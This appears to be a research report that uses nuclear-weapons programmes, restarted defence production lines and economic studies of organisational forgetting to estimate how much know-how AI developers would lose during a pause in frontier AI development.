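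Even so, a Los Alamos physicist told Gibson that people still need five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design physics. Designers gave MacKenzie and Spinardi about the same figure three decades earlier, before the new teaching methods and with far slower computers. For the W93 team, the laboratory has gathered the essential reading into one online package, which it estimates saves each newcomer 55 hours of searching. That estimate and the five to ten years concern different jobs, so they are not directly comparable, but 55 hours is a small part of a learning period of several years. Better documents seem to have helped newcomers get started without shortening their training much.

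A cadre also has to give recruits a reason to join. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes a scientist, Mercer-Smith, who joined Los Alamos in 1983 because he was worried that the best Soviet physicists were disappearing into closed cities to build weapons. Asked whether he would join today, he said no, because it would not have occurred to him that the work was important. He is only one person, but an AI company that kept a small team through a pause might face the same difficulty, since maintaining old models would be a less exciting career than building new ones.

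### Could a disarmed state rebuild quickly?

The speed of rebuilding matters a great deal to anyone who wants to abolish nuclear weapons. If a state could rebuild its arsenal in a few months, its neighbours might fear that it would rearm suddenly and be reluctant to disarm, though they might also be reassured that they could respond in kind. If rebuilding took many years, they would have less to fear from a state that cheated, but less chance of catching up if it had a head start.

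MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons why redeveloping nuclear weapons should be easier than inventing them was, even after a long break. People would know it could be done, which helps governments decide to spend the money. The Soviet Union had only a modest research project until the American bombs of 1945 and then made it a top priority, and the British test of 1952 helped persuade France that a bomb was within its means. Related skills would also survive in nuclear power stations and other industries. Finally, a government in a hurry might settle for a crude weapon and avoid most of the work that earlier programmes took on.

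They therefore compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. After a long break, even a state with detailed records would need considerable effort to rebuild its weapons, and in an open world other states might notice in time. They add that disarmament would also require nuclear materials to be controlled and governments to believe they were safer without the weapons.

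Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, including its materials, skills and institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. On this view, estimates of how fast designers forget are misleading unless they also consider whether the designers' factories and employers still exist. A few experts who have forgotten some of their skills could be productive sooner in a working laboratory than a larger group of skilled experts who have no laboratory.

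The same point limits how well the nuclear cases apply to AI. Most of the effort in every early bomb programme went into making uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, and a pause might leave the data centres standing and in use for other purposes. A restart would then resemble a bomb programme that already had its material, which none of the countries in the table had at the start. Those countries' timetables are therefore probably longer than an AI company would need. They would be a better guide if a treaty had also dismantled the data centres.

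### Generations and years

The uninvention argument concerns a break of two generations, long enough for everyone with first-hand experience to retire or die. Most proposed AI pauses would last for years, although MIRI's draft treaty allows for decades. After five years, nearly everyone who had trained frontier models would still be alive and most would be of working age, so disuse and dispersal, rather than death, would threaten their knowledge. The pause might affect the newest researchers most. If learning to train frontier models took as long as learning to design weapons, someone who joined a year before the pause would have to stop well before becoming useful.

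The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, while its laboratories carried on with other work. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to rely on and trust their computer codes more during those years, particularly after some senior staff left towards the end. One recalled colleagues who began to "lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons then in service.

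These are recollections from thirty years later, some of them from people who did not want another moratorium, and designers now believe they understand the effect. But the three-year gap does not seem to have made anyone forget how to design a weapon. The designers grew more confident in their models while they had no way to check them, and they discovered the mistake only when they could test again. AI researchers who spent a pause predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones could make the same kind of mistake, and their first chance to discover it would be the first full-scale training run after the pause.

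## Case histories of programmes restarted after a gap

American weapons designers kept their jobs when testing stopped, but in some other programmes the work ended, most of the people left, and years later a government or company wanted the product again. These cases are closer to what would follow a full halt to AI development. They differ in how long the gap lasted, what survived it, what turned out to be missing, and how much time and money recovery took.

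### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by the US Navy's Trident missiles. Workers made it in the 1980s, and the government later closed the production facility. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, officials decided in 2000 to make it again for a refurbished version of the warhead. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible, had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make it.

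The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked into the reasons and found, in a passage quoted by Fox News, that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The agency also had no working facility. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* lists three approaches the agency tried at once: building a new plant, making small quantities at a temporary site, and developing a less hazardous substitute. The new plant cost $50 million.

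Staff rebuilt the process from existing historical records, and a Los Alamos journal published "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" in 2009. Recovery therefore took at most nine years from the decision to restart, including construction, and it delayed the refurbishment of the warhead.

People disagree about how serious the loss was. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said that the difficulties were normal for any complex new production process, though retirements had made them worse, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that the loss had been used to argue for designing new warheads, and claims that recovery had only required giving the work some emphasis. NNSA had an interest in defending its competence, and the campaigners were arguing against new warheads. Both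 accounts fit the dates, which suggest that a team could recover the knowledge without most of the original staff, but not quickly.

### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The United States made pits at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado until 1989, when production stopped after federal agents raided the plant over environmental violations. Seven years later, the government told Los Alamos to re-establish pit production, starting with a limited number for one warhead, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008). GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1998) reports that two years after that order, the plans were still changing and the Department of Energy expected to have only a limited capacity by fiscal year 2007.

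Los Alamos made about ten plutonium pits a year from 2007 to 2012, but regular production did not resume. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), GAO reported that NNSA had been told to make at least 80 a year by 2030 but had no comprehensive cost estimate or schedule covering all the necessary work. The plan would split production between two sites, with Los Alamos making 30 a year.

The United States could make a few pits again 18 years after Rocky Flats closed, but after 34 years it still could not make them in quantity. Forgetting explains only part of this delay, because the government waited seven years before ordering a restart and had lost its factory as well as its workforce. Many of the documents survived, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) cites the Rocky Flats production records as an example of old data helping current work. The long wait between the first few pits and full production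 resembles the difference between reproduction time and recovery time.

### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain's programme to build Astute-class nuclear-powered attack submarines is the best documented of these troubled restarts. RAND, a non-profit American research institute, reviewed it for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011).

The length of the gap depended on the skill. Almost 20 years had passed since the previous class, the Vanguard, was designed, but the first Astute keel was laid only about eight years after the last Vanguard keel. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had not tested and commissioned a nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first boat of a new class for almost 17.

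The yard survived, but employment there fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Building surface ships kept some people busy, but these ships were much simpler than submarines. Once Astute began, both kinds of work needed the same designers. The Ministry had planned to save money by reusing equipment from earlier classes, but most of it was no longer available because many suppliers had left the business when orders stopped. The Ministry expected four of the 13 major systems to need a new design, but ten were new or extensively modified.

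Some of the missing knowledge was tacit. Barrow's craftsmen had worked from drawings with little detail and relied on years of experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. An outsider with a complete set of those drawings would not have known how to build the submarine. Astute's designers used new software that produced far more detailed drawings, which clashed with the habits of the remaining workers and so caused more delay.

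In 2003 the Ministry asked for help from Electric Boat, an American company that had continued to design and build submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the project, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest in the United States. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard's workers to fit out large sections of the submarine before joining them together. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director. Like the Russian physicist who visited Glasgow, these people passed on a skill in person, but they taught Barrow's workers Electric Boat's current methods rather than the ones the yard had lost.

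By 2009 the first boat was 57 months late, and the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, above the original contract price. RAND considers the gap a major cause but does not estimate its share of the overrun, and much else went wrong:

- The Ministry gave responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, and cut its own staff at the yard from about 50 to four.
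- The contract set out some 13,000 technical requirements, some of them contradictory.
- The yard earned payments for installing pipes and cables, so it fitted them before the design was complete and later had to rip some of them out.
- Negotiators reduced the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million.
- Inflation was higher than forecast, and changes in nuclear regulation added work.

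Several of these problems had the same cause as the gap. After the Cold War, Britain wanted to spend less on defence and employ fewer officials, so at about the same time it lost submarine builders and the civil servants who knew how to supervise them. RAND recommends that governments estimate in advance what rebuilding skills will cost, which neither the Ministry nor the contractor did. It does not conclude that governments should avoid every gap.

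### Paying a cadre to stay

In 2005 RAND advised the Ministry to preserve skills by keeping about 200 submarine designers, engineers and draughtsmen continuously employed. It thought this might cost £15 million a year, or £75,000 per person. Some specialities would need only a few people, but others, such as marine engineering and systems engineering, would need about two dozen each.

The Astute overrun would have paid for this cadre for 90 years. Even if the gap caused only a tenth of the overrun, that tenth would have paid for nine years. However, the comparison overstates the case for the cadre, because 200 designers could not have replaced the missing shipbuilders and suppliers or repaired the contract.

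Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, reached much higher numbers for the United States. They estimated that designing the next submarine would cost least if Electric Boat kept at least about 800 designers and engineers through the gap and the other American submarine yard kept about 1,050. These figures are higher partly because they include people who would have had work anyway, but mainly because they are the numbers that minimise cost, while the British figure is the minimum needed to preserve every speciality.

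The American team compared the cost of keeping various numbers of people through the gap with the cost of letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it later. It assumed that the next design would begin in 2014 and take 15 years. Keeping people was cheaper, and reasonable changes to the workload or starting date raised or lowered the best number to keep by a few hundred.

Keeping someone through a gap saves money only if their pay and overheads for those years come to less than the cost of replacing them, which includes recruitment, training, and slower work and more mistakes in the meantime. At £75,000 a year, keeping one person through a five-year gap costs £375,000. This gets harder to justify as the gap grows, but the first few people kept in each speciality are worth more than the rest because they can teach everyone hired later.

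Besides money, a cadre needs work that exercises its skills, and according to both studies, there would probably not be enough of it. The British study considered improving the existing submarine, drawing up designs that might never be built, and designing underwater drones. It concluded that all of these together would provide somewhat too little work, and not quite the right kind. Schank and colleagues recommended that the Navy seriously consider starting the next design by 2009 and spreading it over 20 years, in preference to keeping extra staff. This schedule would leave hardly any gap and no need to pay people without work. A treaty that only capped the size of training runs would allow AI companies to do something similar.

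### Restarts that went smoothly

Many restarts cause much less trouble. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993) examined American military production lines that had closed and reopened. The researchers looked for examples among all kinds of major weapons, but found usable data only for aircraft, helicopters and missiles. Their data came from seven programmes that had restarted, including the B-1 bomber, the C-5 transport and the U-2R spy plane, and from proposals for restarts that companies had planned in detail.

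Restarted production lines took one or two years less than the original lines to go from contract to first delivery. For major aircraft, a restarted line took about three years, roughly as long as suppliers needed to deliver the slowest parts. The one-off work of engineering, tooling and planning required only about a tenth of the original labour in the two programmes with separate figures, the C-5 and the proposed S-3 restart.

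The recurring labour (the work repeated for every aircraft) shows how much efficiency the lines had lost. Manufacturers usually get faster with practice, and on an "80 per cent learning curve" each doubling of the number built cuts the labour per aircraft to 80 per cent of its previous level. If the first aircraft takes *L* hours of labour, the *n*th takes

*L* × *n*^(log₂ 0.8).

Birkler and colleagues found that production labour in the original aircraft programmes followed an 80 per cent curve on average, meaning that labour per aircraft fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. On that curve, the 100th aircraft takes about 23 per cent as much labour as the first. After a restart, the first aircraft took about 52 per cent as much labour as the original first one, and labour then fell more slowly, following an 88 per cent curve on average.

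Suppose that a line with these average figures closed after 100 aircraft. It could reproduce its old product as soon as it restarted, at a moderate extra cost. But the first aircraft would take more than twice the labour of the last one before the closure, and the line would have to build about 90 more to regain its old efficiency. This calculation combines averages from different programmes, so it illustrates the pattern rather than describing any particular aircraft.

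The length of the gap did not help to predict recurring labour after a restart, although it did seem to affect total costs, which include one-off preparations. Manufacturers at a RAND workshop agreed that a production line loses whatever learning it will lose within the first year or two. Lockheed reported that some learning survived even a ten-year gap, as long as the approach to tooling stayed the same, whereas under a 1957 Air Force planning model all of it would be gone after four years. Even a short gap can be expensive. After a 13-month break in production of the AH-1G helicopter, the next 244 helicopters cost about 24 per cent more on average than they would have without the break.

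### Preparing to close

The RAND team also asked manufacturers what they should save when a line closes. The resulting list of 40 items includes drawings, test procedures, software source code, supplier lists and tools. The manufacturers considered 26 of them essential, and only three of those were expensive to store: assembly tools, master gauges and unique machines. Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money storing tools from the first version of the B-1, and estimated that this saved around $1 billion when production restarted.

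The manufacturers considered lists of key staff and videos of people at work optional. The researchers nevertheless recommended filming the work and interviewing important staff, because planners should assume that almost none of the original workers would return. They wanted planning to begin no later than the last production order, since some suppliers finish their part years before the final aircraft leaves the factory. They also wanted the government to pay, because a company has little reason to spend money on a restart that may never happen.

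Most of the equivalent items at an AI company, such as code, training data and logs, would be cheap to store. But the company would have the same weak incentive to organise them for people unfamiliar with them, especially if it expected the pause to be permanent.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Length of gap | What survived | What proved missing | Time and cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
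| Fogbank | About a decade or more before the decision to restart | Some production records | Nearly all experienced staff, many records, a working plant | Up to nine years; $50 million for a new plant; a delayed warhead refurbishment |
| Plutonium pits | No regular production since 1989 | Production records and a weapons laboratory | A factory and its workforce | 18 years to limited production; regular production not restored by 2023, and no full cost estimate |
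| Astute submarines | Almost 20 years in design, about eight between keels | A shipyard with about 3,000 workers | Designers, experienced builders, suppliers and government supervisors | 57 months late and £1.35 billion over the contract price, partly for other reasons |
| AH-1G helicopter | 13 months | Not reported | Not reported | About 24 per cent higher average cost for the next 244 |
| Seven aircraft and missile lines | Varied | The manufacturers, most documents and some tools | Part of the efficiency gained through practice | About three years to the first delivery for major aircraft; about half the original production labour for the first unit |

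The famous cases are a biased sample, because auditors and journalists write about a warhead delayed by forgotten knowledge, while a helicopter factory that reopens on schedule gets little attention outside the industry. The 1993 review partly corrects for this because its search covered restarts of every kind. But its sample is also biased, since governments and companies tend to restart the lines that look easiest. In the C-5 and S-3 programmes, for example, the companies had kept making spare parts and doing maintenance after the lines closed. The review had no data on restarts where the original manufacturer had disappeared, and its stated caveat is that its results might not hold if a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed. A long, worldwide AI pause could produce those conditions.

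The easy and hard restarts also differ in whether the design was new. The aircraft companies mostly rebuilt a proven design, sometimes with improvements, but the Barrow shipyard had to design a new submarine while relearning how to build one. This difference may matter more than the length of the gap. An AI company would face the same difference between retraining its last model and designing a successor.

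Among these cases, Astute depended most clearly on experts who were still practising. The Ministry failed to get its programme moving with the staff and documents left in Britain, then succeeded with help from people at Electric Boat. Fogbank comes closest to recovery from documents, since its new makers had little help from the old ones. But although "almost all" the experts had gone, some remained, and the agency could draw on specialists in other laboratories and in industry. The aircraft lines restarted from documents and tools, but in companies that still employed people who knew how to build aircraft. Los Alamos had both the pit production records and its own weapons staff, so that case cannot show how much it could have done with only one of them.

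## Statistical estimates of how fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to estimate a general rate at which organisations lose know-how, which the restarted defence programmes do not give because each had its own reasons for delay. They study organisations that kept detailed records, look for periods when output fell, and check whether later units took more labour than the organisation's past experience would suggest. Their estimates of how much experience survives a year range from about 3 per cent to all of it.

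### The learning curve with forgetting

The ordinary learning curve, which RAND used for aircraft production, treats all past output alike, so an aircraft built twenty years ago counts for as much as one built last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) dropped this assumption and let old experience lose its value. In its simplest form, their model has two equations:

*c* = *A* × *K*^(−*b*)

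*K*(*t*) = *δ* × *K*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t*)

- *c* is the cost of one unit, usually in hours of labour.
- *K* is the organisation's stock of experience, measured in units of output.
- *A* is the cost of a unit when *K* equals 1, which is roughly the cost of the first one.
- *b* determines how quickly cost falls as experience grows. Doubling *K* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so a *b* of 0.32 means a fall of 20 per cent.
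- *t* is the month, and *q*(*t*) is the new output that month.
- *δ* is the retention rate, the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, the organisation forgets nothing and the ordinary learning curve returns.

When production stops, *q* is zero and *K* shrinks by the same proportion every month. After *n* months the organisation has a fraction *δ*^*n* of its old experience left, and its cost per unit has risen by a factor of *δ*^(−*bn*).

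Forgetting also limits how much experience an organisation can build during normal work. *K* stops growing when each month's output only replaces what the organisation forgets, at *K* = *q* / (1 − *δ*). If *δ* is 0.96, this ceiling is 25 months of output, and a firm that has produced steadily for twenty years has hardly more usable experience than one that has done so for eight. If *δ* is 0.85, the ceiling is less than seven months.

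Economists can estimate *δ* only from production records in which output has risen and fallen sharply. Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) that when output is smooth, the same data might fit either a learning rate of 20 per cent with no forgetting or a learning rate of 25 per cent with 5 per cent forgetting.

### Wartime ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated their model using the production of Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War, and concluded that yards forgot very quickly. A blog post, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary by the author Hidalgo, who puts their estimate at 15 to 25 per cent of knowledge lost each month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would have 3 to 14 per cent of its knowledge left after a year.

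Two of the same researchers later found forgetting in pizza shops. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, by Darr, Argote and Epple, uses weekly data from 36 shops in south-western Pennsylvania over a year and a half. The shops had ten owners, all franchisees of one company. Costs fell as the shops gained experience, but the knowledge they gained faded. Benkard puts the monthly retention rates in the ship and pizza studies at between 0.75 and 0.85.

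Peter Thompson then went back to the original shipbuilding records in the US National Archives and, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), added data on the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of their ships. Including investment noticeably changed the estimated rate of learning, and part of the apparent productivity gain came from building worse ships. A change in quality can also look like forgetting. If a yard goes back to building carefully after a period of haste, its hours per ship will rise even though nobody has forgotten anything.

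Six years later, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) estimated the rate of forgetting directly. Thompson controlled for changes in the mix of ships that each yard built and tried several forms of the learning curve. His rates were much smaller than earlier estimates, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo, summarising Thompson's work, instead reports a loss of 3 to 6 per cent a month and says that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years. Hidalgo's range is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Thompson's own conclusion, so it is safer to read it as the upper part of a range that starts at zero.

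The best-known evidence for very fast forgetting therefore largely disappeared when someone collected better data on the same shipyards.

### The L-1011 airliner

Benkard studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body passenger jet. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and gave him the labour hours for each one, though he could use the data for 238. Unstable demand made annual output vary between 4 and 42 aircraft, and economists need such variation to separate forgetting from learning.

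The hours closely followed an ordinary learning curve for the first 112 aircraft. The 112th, built in the fifth year, took about 226,000 hours, a sixth of what the first had taken. Hours per aircraft then rose to a second peak at the 181st, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. The ordinary learning curve cannot explain this rise.

Benkard considered several other explanations. Lockheed's machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but output was already very low and hours per aircraft peaked more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest. Instead, they peaked when output had recovered, as one would expect if the company laid off experienced workers in the slump and had to train others when orders returned.

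Adding *δ* to the model removed roughly three-quarters of the remaining error. Benkard's preferred estimate of *δ* is 0.96 a month, which means that Lockheed retained 61 per cent of its experience after a year. The statistical margin of error is small, but the estimate also depends on what else the model includes. Across the versions he reports, *δ* ranges from 0.946 to 0.960, which corresponds to retaining between 51 and 61 per cent of experience after a year.

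The main reason for this sensitivity is that Lockheed introduced a new version of the aircraft, the L-1011-500, in 1978, just as the labour hours were rising. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold. Benkard estimated that experience with the older versions counted for only about 70 per cent when workers built the new one, so the first L-1011-500 took about 25 per cent more labour than an older version would have. In a model that does not account for the new version, these extra hours count as forgetting. In his main results, allowing for it raised the estimated retention from 55 to 61 per cent a year.

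Benkard thinks much of the 39 per cent annual loss came from people leaving or changing jobs, rather than from workers forgetting their skills. Under Lockheed's agreement with the machinists' union, senior workers could claim a better position when one opened, and could take junior colleagues' positions when the company made cuts. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. A company could therefore lose productive knowledge even if no one left or forgot how to do their old job.

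### Departures and fading skills

*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates forgetting caused by people leaving from forgetting caused by people losing their skills, which company totals cannot do. It uses records of every ambulance run for an injured patient in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. The records link each run to individual paramedics. Dispatchers send whichever crew is free and nearby, so a company has little chance to mask a crew's weakness by giving it easy cases.

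In their model, staff who remain keep a share *λ* of the value of their experience from one period to the next, and the company keeps a smaller share *γ* of the experience of those who leave. A newcomer's recent experience may also be worth less than a veteran's. If it is worth the same, skill decay accounts for (1 − *λ*) / (1 − *γ*) of the forgetting and turnover for (*λ* − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*). For example, if *λ* is 0.9 and *γ* is 0.7, skill decay causes a third of the forgetting and turnover causes two-thirds.

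These values are invented, but their proportions match David and Brachet's finding that turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as skill decay did. The ratio comes from an industry where low pay, stress and irregular hours make staff hard to keep. David and Brachet note that when people leave quickly, their skills have little time to fade on the job, which makes turnover look relatively more important. During a pause, skill decay could matter more than turnover for a team that a company kept together on other work, because nobody would leave but everyone would be out of practice.

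The distinction affects how a company should prepare for a pause. Better pay reduces departures, but it doesn't preserve the skills of people who stay and never practise. They need refresher work. Poor records make both problems worse, because they leave existing staff with nothing to refresh their memories and new staff with nothing to learn from.

Psychologists have measured more directly how individuals lose skills, and Winfred Arthur Jr. and colleagues reviewed much of this work in 1998. According to research that David and Brachet cite, how much a person forgets depends mainly on how much they had learned and how long ago. Speed declines more than accuracy, and people forget tasks with a fixed sequence of steps fastest.

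An engineer returning to AI after three years would therefore probably have most trouble with long procedures, such as starting up a large cluster in the right order. Those skills are also the easiest to preserve, because engineers can record a fixed sequence in a checklist or automate it with a script. It is less clear how fast people lose the ability to judge from a loss curve whether a training run is in trouble. Most studies of organisational forgetting come from industries with fixed procedures, so they may overstate how quickly this judgement fades.

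### What a three-year gap would do to unit cost

Suppose a factory with a normal 20 per cent learning curve stops for three years. At Benkard's retention rate of 61 per cent a year, it restarts with 0.61³, or about 23 per cent, of its experience. The first unit after the gap costs 0.23^(−0.32), or 1.6, times as much as the last one before it.

The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates, always with *b* at 0.32.

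| Monthly retention (*δ*) | Basis | Experience left after one year | After three years | Unit cost on restart, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Fast end of the early ship and pizza estimates | 3% | Almost none | 27 times |
| 0.85 | Slow end of the same estimates | 14% | 0.3% | 6.5 times |
| 0.94 | *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, upper figure for Thompson | 48% | 11% | 2 times |
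| 0.96 | Benkard | 61% | 23% | 1.6 times |
| 0.97 | *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, lower figure for Thompson | 69% | 33% | 1.4 times |
| 1.00 | Thompson, if forgetting was zero | 100% | 100% | No change |

The top two rows cannot be right. If a factory with 100 units' worth of experience forgot everything, its unit cost would return to that of its first unit, which on this curve is only about 4.4 times the cost before the gap. The formula gives higher numbers because it lets *K* fall below its starting value, which would make the former experts worse than people who had never tried. At a retention rate of 0.85, this factory's *K* would fall to its starting value after 28 months. A sensible reading of the fast estimates is that the factory starts again from the beginning, whether the gap lasts three years or thirty.

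The 60 per cent in the example is also low for a company that resembled Lockheed, because it takes *δ* from one study and *b* from another. If workers were forgetting as they learned, they must have been learning faster than the raw figures showed, so Benkard's estimate of *b* rose to about 0.63 when he allowed for forgetting. With both of his estimates, the first unit after a three-year gap costs about 2.5 times as much as before.

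Costs would soon fall. Suppose the factory had reached its ceiling of experience before the gap and returned to its old rate of output immediately afterwards. With a retention rate of 0.96 and *b* at 0.32, the extra cost would fall from 60 per cent to 30 per cent in about eight months, but take about 27 months to reach 10 per cent. Workers would learn a lot from the first few units because the factory would have so little experience left, and they would learn less from later ones.

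A small amount of continued work also helps more than its size suggests. If the factory had kept producing at a fifth of its old rate during the three years, it would have kept 38 per cent of its experience instead of 23, and the extra cost would be 36 per cent. Even in an indefinite slowdown, experience would not fall below a fifth of its old level, and the extra cost would not exceed about 67 per cent. These figures support keeping a cadre at work, provided that the work is close enough to the old kind. Benkard's figure of 70 per cent for a slightly different version of the same aircraft suggests that it would have to be very close.

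### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about whether forgetting explains the figures at all. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski re-examined the L-1011 alongside the MD-80, a smaller McDonnell Douglas airliner. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked for the company as economists on the MD-80's costs. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports their finding that production costs also rise when parts run short, when workers strike, and when airlines with grounded aircraft demand parts from unfinished ones on the assembly line. A model that included these disruptions followed the MD-80's costs closely without any organisational forgetting. Lockheed's figures on parts shortages were not available, so they used a substitute measure for the L-1011, and forgetting again seemed to matter much less than Benkard had found.

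They also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal, which they attributed to individual workers getting out of practice. The small rise is only weak evidence against Benkard's estimates, under which a company that stopped completely for three months would lose just 12 per cent of its experience and need about 8 per cent more labour per aircraft. The quick return to normal is harder to reconcile with his model, in which a company needs about 17 months of normal production to recover half of the lost experience.

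A strike is also a mild interruption. Supervisors and managers stayed in practice by taking the strikers' places on the line, and the strikers came back afterwards. The result is good evidence that an organisation loses little over a few months if some experienced staff keep working and the rest return, but it doesn't show how much a team loses after dispersing for several years.

The estimates also depend on the choice of learning curve. Thompson (2010) reviewed the field in *Learning by Doing* and found that when costs keep falling for a long time, something other than repetition is usually helping, such as new equipment or deliberate improvements. If an economist credits repetition with gains that came from investment, a slowdown in investment will look like forgetting. In both the shipyard and airliner disputes, the estimated rate of forgetting fell each time researchers measured more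 of the other things affecting cost.

Real differences between organisations probably explain some of the spread too. Benkard observed that the three industries where researchers had by then found forgetting (ships, aircraft and franchises) all relied heavily on labour and on learning by individual workers, and had staff who changed jobs often. A firm may also be able to influence its rate of forgetting, for example by avoiding layoffs in a slump or arranging to rehire laid-off staff. If so, no single value of *δ* is correct, and a company that prepared for a pause could expect to forget less than Lockheed did.

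None of these studies observed an organisation that stopped completely for years. Lockheed built at least four aircraft even in its worst year. The figures for a three-year gap therefore extrapolate a monthly rate far beyond the conditions in which it was measured, and they assume that the rate stays constant. If the manufacturers at RAND's workshop were right that the loss stops after a year or two, a model fitted to short slumps could be roughly correct for the first year of a pause but much too pessimistic for the fifth.

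### How far this applies to AI research

The model describes people who do the same job repeatedly. Lockheed deliberately kept its methods the same, and industry executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could disrupt workers' routines and set production back. AI researchers change their methods every year and rarely want to build the same AI model twice. The closest equivalent of a repeated unit is a restarting team's first attempt to rebuild the best AI model from before the pause, and the worked example gives at most a rough idea of how much extra staff time this would take.

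Frequent change reduces the value of old experience even when nobody stops working. Benkard estimates that Lockheed lost 30 per cent of its relevant experience when it moved to a slightly different version of the L-1011, as much as it would have lost in almost nine months without production. An AI company that adopts a new model design or a new type of chip presumably loses some experience in the same way, so part of the know-how that a pause would destroy would have gone out of date anyway. David and Brachet similarly argue that a company loses less when experienced people leave if new technology is already making their experience obsolete.

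A worldwide ban on research would partly cancel this effect. If nobody could develop new training methods, the old ones would still be the best available when the pause ended, and people who remembered them would be more valuable than if the field had moved on. Only changes in hardware and supporting software would still make their knowledge outdated.

AI teams also store experience differently from aircraft factories. Benkard contrasts aircraft building, where workers get better through repetition, with chemical processing and semiconductors, where engineers make constant small adjustments to the process. Much of what an AI team learns similarly goes into its code and settings, and does not depend on the same people staying. However, Lockheed's experience declined while the company was still building aircraft and employed many of the people who knew how. A full halt would remove both the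 practice and most of the staff, so a retention rate of 61 per cent a year might be too optimistic for the knowledge that remains in people's heads.

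## Natural experiments on scientists who were dismissed, dispersed or stopped

It was impossible to tell from production records alone how much knowledge Lockheed lost, because other things could also have raised its costs. Economists who study science can sometimes avoid this problem by using a natural experiment, an outside event that removes people, equipment or permission to work for reasons unrelated to how well the work was going. They compare the people or places affected by the event with similar ones that were not. If both groups were following the same trend beforehand, a gap that opens afterwards is good evidence of the event's effect.

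Natural experiments estimate the effect of losing people better than any case history can. But they need a comparison group that carried on as usual, so they can only measure the effects of shocks that left much of the field, or a neighbouring field, still working.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Neither event singled out departments whose research was already in decline. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare how much people and facilities mattered to science departments in Germany and Austria.

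Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. The same percentage loss of physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much, and the department later recovered.

*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) summarises Waldinger's earlier study of individual scientists. Those who lost a coauthor published less, but losing other colleagues at the same university had no such effect. A department's lasting decline therefore probably came mostly from losing the work of those who left and failing to find equally good replacements, rather than from the remaining scientists becoming worse at their work.

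The dismissed scientists could not return while the regime lasted. After an AI pause, most former researchers could come back if offered enough, so Waldinger's long-run result probably overstates the lasting loss for a company that can rehire its old staff. It applies better to a company whose staff have settled into other careers.

Equipment still matters. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of fires, explosions and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less afterwards, and the reduction lasted. A university can rebuild an ordinary lecture hall or laboratory from general plans, but an instrument that a group has adapted over many years contains some of the group's own know-how. Standard AI chips are replaceable because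 a company can buy new ones. A large cluster and the software a team has tuned to run on it may be more like the adapted instrument. If the operators reassigned the cluster to other work during a pause, the team could lose the match between cluster and software even if the chips stayed in place.

### The loss of one collaborator

Researchers can use deaths to study what happens when a team loses one member. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 academics who died early and unexpectedly, and who were eminent by funding, citations, membership of the National Academy of Sciences or similar criteria. According to UC San Diego, where one of the three researchers worked, the study followed 8,220 scientists who had written papers with these academics.

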